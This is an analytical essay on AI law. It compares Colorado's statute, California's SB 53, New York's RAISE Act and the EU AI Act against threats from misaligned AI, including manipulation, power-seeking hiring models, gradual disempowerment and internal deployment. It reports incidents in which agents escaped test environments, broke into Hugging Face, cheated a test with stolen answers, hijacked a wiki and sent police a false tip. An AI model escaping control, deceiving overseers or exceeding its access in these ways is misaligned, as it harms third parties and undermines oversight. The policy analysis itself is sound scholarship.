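The test does catch some misaligned models, and this kind of misalignment can arise in simple ways. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It had learned the wrong goal in training, where going to that place and collecting the coin gave the same result.

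A screening model could fail in the same way. Suppose a company trains one on data about its past engineers, and the best engineers all happened to have worked in banking. The company wants good engineers, but the model learns to select for banking experience. It then rejects 300 qualified applicants from other industries.

Colorado's law clearly applies, so each rejected applicant can ask for a human review. The law requires a trained reviewer who considers the available primary evidence, does not default to the model's output, and can learn the principal factors behind that output. If three of the 300 ask for a review, a conscientious reviewer may well reverse all three rejections.

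The law gives the applicant a way to reverse her own outcome, but the model would still select for bankers afterward. The law doesn't require the company to find out why the model got her case wrong or whether it made the same mistake with the other 297. A good reviewer might ask anyway, especially if she saw the same odd factor three times.

The developer's duties help a little more. The developer must document the model's known limits and notify the companies that use it of updates likely to change its output materially, so if anyone discovers the fault, every customer should hear about it. But these duties cover only what the developer knows, which excludes a misalignment that nobody has discovered. Rejected applicants can also request the model's name and version, which could help them find out that several employers had rejected them using the same software.

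The remedies work even less well when the danger comes from the people the model selects. If a misaligned model favours candidates who will be careless about supervising AI systems, the explanations go to the careful candidates it rejected, and the successful candidates have no reason to complain.

### A model that manipulates one official

The minister in the table is an identifiable person, and the assistant has done something to her. It may have studied her emails to learn which arguments work on her. This doesn't count under the test, because her decision is about a power station.

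The answer might change if she were an official deciding on someone's welfare claim, because the assistant's output would then help to decide something about a person in a covered domain. But Colorado excludes using a system to summarise, organise or present information for human review, provided it produces no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. An assistant could leave the strongest evidence for a claim out of its summary without recommending anything. A lawyer could argue that choosing what to omit involves an inference about the claimant, but it is far from clear that a court would agree. The official would also have little reason to suspect that the law applied, since she would believe she had reached her own conclusion.

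Critch and Russell tell a story in which software manipulates people without planning to. A company sells software that helps governments negotiate with each other, and the software learns from how much its users engage with it. It satisfies individual officials by getting good at settling the small disputes that annoy them. Meanwhile, the agreements it drafts grow so complicated that the governments can't manage their foreign affairs without it. Trade declines and wars become more frequent. The software has influenced hundreds of officials without making a decision about any of them.

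A law can protect people from manipulation without requiring a decision about them. The EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort someone's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to that person or to others. Including harm to others matters here because most victims of an unsafe power station would be people other than the minister. It would still be difficult to prove that an assistant manipulated the minister rather than just gave her bad advice.

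### Power through ordinary hiring decisions

In a hypothetical case, 50 companies use the same model to choose staff who will supervise their AI agents. Each company fills 20 posts, and for each post the model picks between two equally qualified finalists, one of whom favours giving AI agents wider permissions. Because the model has learned to prefer people who will give AI systems more power, it picks that finalist 60% of the time, while a neutral model would do so about half the time.

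Each company ends up with about 12 such employees instead of the expected 10. Chance would produce 12 or more about a quarter of the time, so an internal audit would find nothing remarkable. Across all 50 companies, the model has placed about 600 such employees, while a neutral model would have placed 500. With 1,000 posts, the standard deviation under neutral selection is about 16, so chance can't plausibly explain the extra 100.

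Every one of these decisions meets the four conditions. If a rejected finalist asked for a review, the reviewer would compare two equally good files and rightly uphold the choice. The harm is in the pattern across decisions, which a review of any single decision would miss. Each company's records would help an investigator, but the law doesn't require anyone to combine the records of 50 companies. Even the annual impact assessments in the statute that Colorado repealed would probably have missed the pattern, because they covered discrimination on grounds such as race and sex, which don't include a person's opinion of AI agents.

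The developer is best placed to notice, since it supplies all 50 companies. Critch and Russell argue that an AI system should behave differently depending on how many copies of it are running. If one chatbot sends one person to Central Park for lunch, she has a pleasant walk, but a million copies giving the same advice would ruin the park for everyone. Similarly, a slight preference in a hiring model matters far more when half an industry uses the model than when a single company does.

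Decisions about individuals can also combine to cause harm without a power-seeking model. In another of Critch and Russell's stories, employers use a public algorithm to check whether an applicant is likely to be arrested in the next year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some steal to get by. The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, so they arrest more of the unemployed, and reports of those arrests feed back into the predictions. The right to correct false data would not help much, because the arrests did happen. The test covers the employers' use of the algorithm, but police use probably falls outside Colorado's covered domains.

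### Failure without a decisive event

Two essays that predate the paper on gradual disempowerment describe how people could lose control without anyone being able to say when it happened. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) begins with the difference between what people want and what they can measure. For example, a police force wants less crime but can measure only reported crime, which it can reduce by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them.

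Machine learning makes it much easier to improve whatever people can measure, so Christiano expected the gap to widen. For a while people would notice and choose better measures. Eventually the system would become too complex for them to correct unaided, and they would leave the corrections to AI systems that were themselves pursuing simple measures. Many people would get richer throughout, and most of them might never agree that something had gone wrong.

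His argument also applies to the test, because the number of appeals is a measure. An employer could reward the system that writes its refusal letters for keeping appeals low. The system might do this by leading to better decisions or by writing letters that sound so reasonable that nobody appeals, and a regulator could not tell which from the number of appeals.

The second half of Christiano's essay is about systems that seek influence. Training keeps systems that perform well, and a system that wanted influence would perform well in order to gain more of it. Selecting for systems that seem trustworthy might only select for those that are better at pretending. Such systems could operate legally for years. This scenario usually ends abruptly, when a war or a cyberattack sets off more failures than society can recover from, but Christiano also describes a quiet version in which leaders find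 that nobody carries out their orders. One commenter objected that these scenarios are less gentle than readers assume, because AI systems would still end up with military force that people could not overcome. The phrase "without a decisive event" therefore describes the loss of control more accurately than the ending.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario in which software takes over the management of companies, and the most automated companies outcompete the rest. These companies increasingly trade with each other, faster than any human auditor can follow. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so it is hard to show a court that consumers have suffered. By the time people realise that the companies no longer serve them, they are too dependent on the companies to shut them down. The companies gradually use up resources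 such as farmland and drinking water.

Critch told the story three times, changing who automates first and how the banks respond, and it ended the same way each time. He compared the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and she catches up. In his story, competition keeps the other companies going, so correcting or closing one would change little. This is what Zwetsloot and Dafoe mean by a structural risk.

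Colorado's law would apply to parts of this scenario. If management software recommends which employees to dismiss, each dismissal is an adverse outcome, and the employee can ask for a human review. The reviewer might correctly conclude that a machine does the job for less. If the company closes a department without assessing anyone in it, the law probably doesn't apply.

A serious objection to Critch's story is that it seems to need ordinary misalignment. An AI system that served its company's shareholders would warn them that the drinking water was running out and work to secure more. A defender can reply that boards afraid of falling behind would tell their systems to consult them less and less, and that each system would drift a little further from what its board wanted. The dispute is about whether to put more effort into aligning each system or into agreements between competitors, and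 an individual-decision test contributes little to either.

### Is the test badly designed?

Seven of the eight threat models in the table fail the test. That count mostly reflects which threats are on the list, so it is weak evidence that the test is badly designed. The test covers hidden bias in hiring and lending, as legislators intended, so a list of complaints that tenants, borrowers and job applicants bring to a lawyer would give nearly the opposite result.

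Broadening the test to cover more threats would also make it worse. If influencing a person counted as deciding about her, every advertisement would need a notice.

Critch and Russell offer a better comparison in food regulation. Small amounts of lead in food can slowly damage people's mental health, but no diner could detect the lead in any one meal. A right to complain to the restaurant would be useless against this, so regulators test the food. The right to complain still works well for problems a diner can notice, such as cold soup.

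The test was designed for another problem, so it is fairer to judge it on how well it deals with that one. It still deserves some criticism by that standard, because Colorado dropped the assessments that might have revealed discrimination across many decisions. Requiring checks of a model's results across all its users would serve the law's original purpose and would sometimes expose a misaligned model as well.

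Treating a law of this kind as a general law on AI would be the larger mistake. A legislature worried about an agent that controls a company's servers needs a trigger that fits that risk, such as the agent's permissions or the damage it could do.

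## Laws triggered by catastrophic or systemic risk

Some recent laws apply because of what an AI model can do or how much damage it could cause, whether or not it decides anything about a person. The main ones are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the part of the EU's AI Act that deals with systemic risk. They impose duties on companies that develop frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. They come much closer than Colorado's law to covering an agent that escapes its test environment or sabotages research. But the American laws cover only very large disasters, and the European one covers only dangers that come from the most advanced models.

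### What counts as a catastrophe in California

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The law's trigger is catastrophic risk. According to the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use of one, will materially contribute to either of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

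- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Suppose an agent escapes from a company's servers and shuts down the computers of several hospitals. The incident is large enough if 60 patients die, but not if 40 die and the hospitals lose $900 million worth of equipment, because it has to meet at least one of the two thresholds in full.

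Property under SB 53 can be intangible, so the theft of $1.2 billion in cryptocurrency would qualify. But a clause in the statute (GovBuddy, *SB 53*) excludes any loss in the value of equity. If a cyberattack wrecks $300 million worth of a company's systems and its shares then lose $5 billion in value, only the $300 million counts as damage.

The equity exemption was not in the original bill. An analysis from the California Legislature lists it among amendments that also dropped independent audits due to start in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Legislators presumably wanted to count the destruction itself and not the resulting loss in equity value, which can be many times larger.

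### What developers must report

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
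- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

Three of the four categories of reportable incident require actual harm. Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI arguably did not have to report the Hugging Face breach. Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, so only the deception category could have applied.

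The breach might meet some of the conditions for that category. OpenAI's agents got around restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. This looks like deception, but they may have used every means available without hiding anything. The test was designed to elicit hacking, but not an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet is materially increased catastrophic risk, because the break-in hurt nobody and the threshold is 50 casualties. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before OpenAI published its technical report, and further details could change whether the agents' behavior counts as deception.

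Their broader objection is that the law makes reporting depend on whether a model was being deceptive or has become more dangerous, which a regulator needs a report to learn. They would require reports of anything unexpected that reveals a dangerous capability or a security failure. This would produce many more reports, some of them trivial, so they suggest letting developers send less urgent ones periodically in aggregated form. This seems reasonable as long as someone at the agency has time to read them.

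### New York's version

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's statute. The amendments brought the Act into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

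The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, along with the four kinds of incident and the equity clause. The two differ mostly in enforcement.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines that it happened, or has enough facts to reasonably believe so |
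| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a statement every two years and pay for the office's costs |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for some employees | None in the Act |

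New York's regulator also has broad power to make rules. California's legislators removed a similar power from their bill, so a state department can only recommend changes to the law's main definitions each year.

New York's shorter deadline matters less than it appears to, because both deadlines start only when the developer learns of the incident. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models, but it did not find a fourth, which happened in January, until August. Even if the January break-in had qualified, neither deadline would have started for about seven months.

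### Slow, cumulative and financial harm

The landlords' software in the earlier example cost tenants $180 million a year in higher rents. After six years the total would be $1.08 billion, which is above California's threshold, but the law would not apply because no single incident caused the loss and raising rents is not on the list of causes. This would be true even if the software were an agent built on a frontier model.

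A single incident is harder to identify when copies of one model fail together. Suppose a shared fault makes agents commit 10,000 errors on one day, each costing $150,000, for a total of $1.5 billion. SB 53 doesn't define "incident", so lawyers could argue over whether this was one incident or 10,000. Insurers went to court over a similar question, whether the attack on the two towers of the World Trade Center was one occurrence or two. If the same errors were spread over a year, they would almost certainly not be a single incident, although the victims would lose just as much. The errors would also need to have a cause listed in the law, and most mistakes are neither crimes nor escapes from control.

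Financial harm is only partly excluded. Theft and extortion are listed causes, and money is property. The equity clause excludes a crash in share prices, even one caused by trading agents at a hundred firms reacting alike. Bonds aren't equity, so the clause would not exclude a collapse in bond prices, but a collapse caused by ordinary trading would still not be covered because ordinary trading is not a listed cause. Harm to shared information falls outside the definition for a simpler reason, which is that covert persuasion can distort an election without injuring anyone or damaging property.

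There is a decent case for limiting these laws to dangers such as a model helping someone build a weapon. No earlier law dealt with that danger, whereas competition and trading rules already deal with markets. A developer can also test whether its model gives such help, but not whether the model, in combination with everyone else's, will make society more fragile over twenty years. A duty to predict this would probably produce pages of boilerplate.

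The controls that SB 53 encourages may also prevent some smaller harms. A developer that monitors its agents for escape attempts may notice when one gets around an access restriction on a city's website. But SB 53 does not require the developer to count or report such cases, and a regulator would need the count to anticipate a cumulative harm.

### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that build on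 the models. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the harm to come from a single incident.

The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as how many businesses use it. The Act sets no minimum revenue, so it covers a start-up with a very large model.

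Article 55 then requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to keep the model secure. The developer must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by act legal, quotes that phrase from the article and notes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

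A code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. It is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it must show some other way of complying. It names four systemic risks that every signatory with such a model must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people at scale.

Signatories must also look for other risks. The code's suggestions include risks to economic security and democratic processes, which SB 53 leaves out. Its deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days.

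So European law can in principle cover harm to an election or an economy. The main limit is that the risk must be "specific" to the most advanced models. In the experiments on price-fixing without an agreement, cheap models and even Q-learning programs kept prices high. A company could fairly argue that this risk is not specific to the most advanced models, however much it costs buyers. The same argument applies to machine-made text on small websites, which an old model can write well.

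### Is this what "systemic" means?

The term "systemic risk" comes mostly from finance. A bank can pose a systemic risk because hundreds of other banks have lent to it, even if its own business is simple.

Philipp Hacker, Lilian Edwards and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (who proposed the accumulative hypothesis) base a critique of the AI Act on this in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. They draw on work about finance, complex systems, climate change and cybersecurity, and argue that the Act reduces systemic risk to the capabilities of frontier models. This definition may exclude discrimination at scale and false statements that models produce systematically, although both could destabilise institutions. It also fits poorly with failures that arise when many AI agents interact. They think the older Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better, and they want the law to include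 collective harms explicitly and to coordinate the two regimes.

The hiring model that 50 companies used in the previous section could be quite small. Like the simple bank with hundreds of lenders, it was dangerous because of its position in the market, not because of any advanced ability. The AI Act includes recruitment on its separate high-risk list, but the duties there concern each system and its risks, and nobody has to add up the results across an industry.

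The code of practice repairs only part of the defect. Signatories are expected to consider whether a risk compounds or cascades, and the code's list of further risks includes discrimination. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act beyond frontier models, and a signatory may conclude that a listed risk isn't systemic in the legal sense.

Deciding who should do the assessment is a more practical difficulty, because a developer, like a trading firm, can't test how its competitors' systems will respond to its own. Banking regulators deal with this by collecting data from every bank and running the tests themselves. If the law defined systemic risk more broadly, an authority would have to do something similar for AI. Otherwise, each company would keep assessing only its own systems and finding the risk acceptable.

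### Internal use in California and New York

Outsiders often can't use the most capable models. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies may run such models with fewer safeguards than the public versions, and may give them access to private code and the ability to start training runs. Users, researchers and journalists soon notice a released model, but they can't observe an internal one, so a regulator may not know that it exists.

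California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both expressly cover a developer's internal use of its own models. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk from that use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Every three months, the developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. California lets the developer set a different schedule if it is reasonable, while in New York the regulator must agree to the change.

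A company counts as a frontier developer once it begins training a frontier model, even if it never releases the model. But it must publish a transparency report on a new model only when it makes the model available to outsiders, and giving it to an outside tester doesn't count. A company could therefore use a model like Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 internally for years without having to publish a report on it, although its quarterly summaries would have to cover any assessments of that internal use.

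Kwon and Casper find several weaknesses in this arrangement. Neither law defines "extensively". The state gets summaries without the underlying test results and has no independent way to check them. A model used inside a company may change weekly through further training or new connections to other systems, but neither law specifies which changes require a new disclosure between the quarterly summaries.

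The phrase "any assessment" creates a further problem. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report depends on having made an assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, a company has a reason to make fewer or weaker ones. A developer that made none would risk a fine, because it must describe its approach in the framework and then follow it, but one shallow assessment a quarter would probably be enough to comply.

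Employees may be the best check on developers, but California's SB 53 protects only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They are protected when they report a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for doing so. A programmer on another team who noticed that an agent had altered a safety experiment would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

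A state may not be able to share all the information it does receive with other parts of government. California's law lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries on internal use. New York's regulator can share both kinds of document with other government bodies. Arnold and Llerena find the restrictions in some state laws confusing because the federal government would take the lead on a threat to national security.

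### Does the AI Act cover a model that stays inside the company?

The AI Act doesn't mention internal deployment by name. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, treats it as an open question whether the Act covers internal deployment and sets out arguments on each side. Most of the dispute concerns three provisions. Article 2(1) lists who the Act covers, Article 2(6) exempts scientific research, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a product's release or first use.

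| Provision | Case for covering internal use | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(1)(a): companies that put a system into service or place a system or model on the market | Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's own use in the EU | A model, unlike a system, is covered only once it is on the market |
| Article 2(1)(b) and (c): users based in the EU, and output used there | Staff in Dublin may use the system, or receive work that it produced in California | A system that only staff in California use has no link to the EU |
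| Article 2(6): systems and models developed and put into service only for scientific research | A model that also writes code for the company's products has another purpose | A model that only runs experiments may have no other purpose |
| Article 2(8): research, testing and development before release or first use | The exemption ends once employees use the system for real work | Everything before public release is part of development |

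Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act applies once a company releases a system internally or externally, or once people in the EU use an internal system's output. Kwon and Casper also read the Act as suggesting that internal use is covered, and they consider the scientific exemption narrow because it requires research to be the sole purpose.

The entry about models and systems is probably the most important in the table. In the Act, a model is the trained program, and a system is a product or tool built around it. The systemic-risk duties apply to companies that place a *model* on the market. A company that builds an internal coding agent has put a system into service, but it isn't obvious that the company has placed the underlying model on any market.

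Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, supports both sides. It treats a model as being on the market when its developer builds it into a system and sells that system or puts it into service. It makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect the rights of individuals. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

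That last sentence favours coverage, since the models in dispute are the ones with systemic risk. The exception might not apply anyway, because a model that writes most of a company's production code is arguably essential to its products. But recitals guide the interpretation of a law and can't create duties by themselves. The condition about individual rights also comes close to an individual-decision test. An agent that corrupts a safety experiment doesn't directly affect anyone's rights, so that condition would leave it within the exception.

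### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

On 2 August 2026, about two weeks after the Hugging Face breach became public, the Commission gained powers to enforce these rules. These powers include evaluating models and fining a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

MLex (2026) reported that the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies by early September. The Commission also told MLex that using a model internally, as in the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Around the same time, it also came to light that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki. OpenAI filed an incident report with the EU, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the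 hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody has explained which duty it was filed under. The agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so none of the code's deadlines clearly applied.

The requests about the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in July became public in October. The AI Office had found the documents the two companies voluntarily provided insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission's requests to leading developers covered external evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

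As of 6 December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

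### Does the research exemption cover an escape?

Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, thinks the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. In remarks to Euronews, reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), he called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent has been put into service because it escaped. The Act's wording supports him, because putting a system into service means supplying it for first use for its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI also never released the model mainly responsible for the attack.

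A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but can if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus that leaves a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, similarly told MLex that the Act can't be read as creating "a regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent is operating in the real world.

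Article 2(8) does not clearly contain such a rule, though the comparison with a virus is a good reason to have one. The exemption depends on whether the company has released the system or put it to use, and its wording does not mention effects on anyone else. Under Recital 25, the Act likewise should not apply to product-oriented testing before that point. The article denies the exemption to "testing in real world conditions", but as *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains, this means temporary tests that a company carries out outside the laboratory to gather data, with prior approval. An accidental escape is unplanned and unapproved, so it hardly fits that description.

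The Commission may have a better argument in Article 55, which requires a developer to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's *development*, as well as from its release and use. Some of the evaluation must also take place before release, which would make little sense if the Act did not cover anything earlier. According to Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which is close to this theory. Scannell's side can answer that Article 55 applies only to a company that places the model on the market, and that without a release the earlier checks have nothing to prepare for.

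The exemption seems likely to protect tests of a model that a company has never released or used for other work. It looks much weaker once employees rely on the model every day, because the company is then no longer only testing it. The incidents disclosed in July are therefore difficult first cases for the Commission. The Commission would have a stronger case over an unreleased model that writes a company's production code, even if that model had never attacked anyone.

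Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that deciding each case separately does not give companies legal certainty. He thinks the Act will need an update if the exemption turns out to cover escapes. He argues that the danger arises when the technology exists, not when a company offers it to the public.

A finding against the companies might also change less than the headlines imply. Stan writes that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market, while Scannell told MLex that it cannot and that fines are its ultimate power. The Act partly reconciles these accounts. Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. None of these measures would undo an escape, and market withdrawal would not affect a model that was never offered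 for sale.

### The five routes to harm under each law

The table compares these laws with Colorado's SB 26-189 for each route to harm. SB 53 and the RAISE Act share a column because their definitions of catastrophic risk match. The European column includes only the duties on systemic risk, not the high-risk list or the Digital Services Act. No entry is marked "covered" because SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European duties all have a threshold for the model, the damage or both. For the two state laws, "above a threshold" means a single incident with a listed cause that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in property damage.

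| Route to harm | Colorado's SB 26-189 | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | AI Act duties on systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to computer systems and infrastructure | Not covered | Covered only above a threshold | Covered only above a threshold: the risk must be specific to the most advanced models and able to spread at scale |
| Market-wide effects of pricing and trading | Not covered, unless a system sets terms for a particular consumer | Not covered, unless the model commits theft, extortion or a cyberattack above the threshold | Mostly not covered, because older models and simpler programs can cause the same harm |
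| Damage to shared information | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only above a threshold: large-scale manipulation by an advanced model may qualify, but a flood of text from ordinary models does not |
| Sabotage of internal work | Not covered | Covered only above a threshold, although some deception of the developer is reportable before anyone is hurt | Covered only above a threshold, and disputed for models that stay inside the company |
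| Small actions that add up | Not covered | Not covered, unless they form a single incident above the threshold | Covered only above a threshold: the actions must stem from the special capabilities of advanced models, which excludes most harm from many ordinary ones |

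## Monitoring and liability when no victim can be named

Laws centred on individuals rely on a person, such as a refused loan applicant, who notices the harm, has a reason to complain and can name the bank. Nobody was in that position when Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and the police learned of it only because Anthropic told them. For harms like this, someone else has to notice the harm and needs a legal right to act. The law also needs a way to decide who pays when the cause is uncertain.

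### Adding up many small effects

Environmental regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A river may cope with the waste from one factory but not from six, and a regulator who looked at each factory alone would approve all six. Cumulative effects assessment avoids this mistake in three steps:

1. Measure the baseline, meaning the state of the river before the new factory opens.
2. Add the effects of other known projects, including approved factories that have yet to open.
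3. Add the new factory's own effects and compare the combined total with what the river can absorb.

The EU's directive on environmental impact assessment requires developers of major projects to consider each project's effects together with those of existing and approved projects. None of the AI laws discussed so far requires this for a fleet of agents, but the method would be fairly easy to apply to one.

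Suppose a county records office can answer 500 requests a day for documents such as deeds and birth certificates. A company plans to launch research agents that will send it 45 requests a day, all of them lawful.

| Source | Requests a day |
|---|---|
| Members of the public (baseline) | 380 |
| First company's agents | 50 |
| Second company's agents | 40 |
| New company's agents | 45 |
| Combined total | 515 |
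| What the office can answer | 500 |

The new agents look harmless on their own because they raise the number of daily requests from 380 to only 425. With the other two fleets, the backlog grows by 15 requests a day. After 100 working days, someone who needs a birth certificate waits three days longer and does not know why.

Averages can mislead because copies of one model tend to make the same mistake at the same time. A new fleet that averaged 25 requests a day would bring the daily total to 495, but if it sent 100 days' worth at once, the office would need about 82 working days to catch up. A useful assessment would therefore cover a bad day as well as a typical one.

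The hardest part is finding the other fleets. A regulator knows about the approved factories because each one needed a permit, but a company can launch agents without telling anyone. The office can also set its baseline too late. If it first measures demand after two fleets have arrived, it will treat 470 requests a day as normal, and later assessments will leave out the burden from those fleets. Fisheries scientists call a similar error a shifting baseline, in which each generation of researchers treats the depleted stock it first encounters as natural.

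### Incident databases and agent identifiers

Databases such as the AI Incident Database, which lists the PocketOS deletion, collect accounts of harm, largely from the press. These accounts are good evidence that a kind of failure can happen, and an engineer can use them to check whether other companies' agents have failed in the same way. They can't show how often it happens, because nobody knows how many agents did the same job without trouble. The databases also omit harms that nobody noticed. The backlog at the records office would probably never appear in one, because no single event caused it.

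A rising count of incidents is also hard to interpret. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes AI companies investigating dozens of possible incidents, then hundreds, then thousands. Agents may well be misbehaving more often, but companies also began searching their old records in July, and a wider search will turn up more incidents even if the agents' behaviour hasn't changed.

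Aviation handles incident reporting better. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise them for unintentional violations that they report promptly. The regulator also knows how many flights take off, so it can turn a count of incidents into a rate. AI developers could publish a comparable figure, such as the number of actions their agents take on other organisations' systems, though SB 53 doesn't require them to include it in incident reports.

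An agent identifier is a label sent with an agent's requests, somewhat like a licence plate. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed such labels. The records office could use them to count each fleet's requests, which would supply the figures missing from its assessment. It could also use them to contact the company behind a sudden flood of requests.

Identifiers would not show whether a request did any harm or why the agent sent it. They also work only for agents that carry them, and an agent that breaks into a server with stolen credentials is unlikely to present its identifier. They are therefore much better suited to monitoring well-run fleets, whose bulk behaviour can cause a lot of cumulative harm, than to monitoring escaped agents. Identifiers could also let websites track the person an agent works for. A registry could reduce that risk by keeping the link between identifier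 and user secret unless a court orders disclosure.

### Smuha's remedies from environmental law

Even a regulator with perfect data needs the power to act on it, and members of the public may need a way to make the regulator act. Smuha took three proposals for meeting these needs from European environmental law, which protects an interest that everyone shares.

She would have public authorities do the oversight, so that enforcement doesn't depend on someone being willing to go to court. Developers and users of AI systems that could damage a societal interest would have to assess the effects beforehand and publish the assessment. A welfare agency that wanted an AI system to help decide claims, for example, would post its assessment on its website and invite comments before buying the system. Once the system was running, the agency would have to evaluate it regularly and let independent auditors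 examine it.

Smuha models her proposal for public monitoring on the European Environment Agency, which gathers independent information on the state of the environment. A similar body could track how AI affects elections or the courts over many years. Smuha concedes that the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill. She suggests breaking the concept into more concrete elements, as the research organisation World Justice Project does in its index of countries.

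Finally, she proposes procedural rights for people who can't show they have been harmed. These come from the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on environmental rights. Anyone could request information about an AI system that a public authority uses, comment before the authority adopts it, and challenge the decision in court if the authority skipped a required step.

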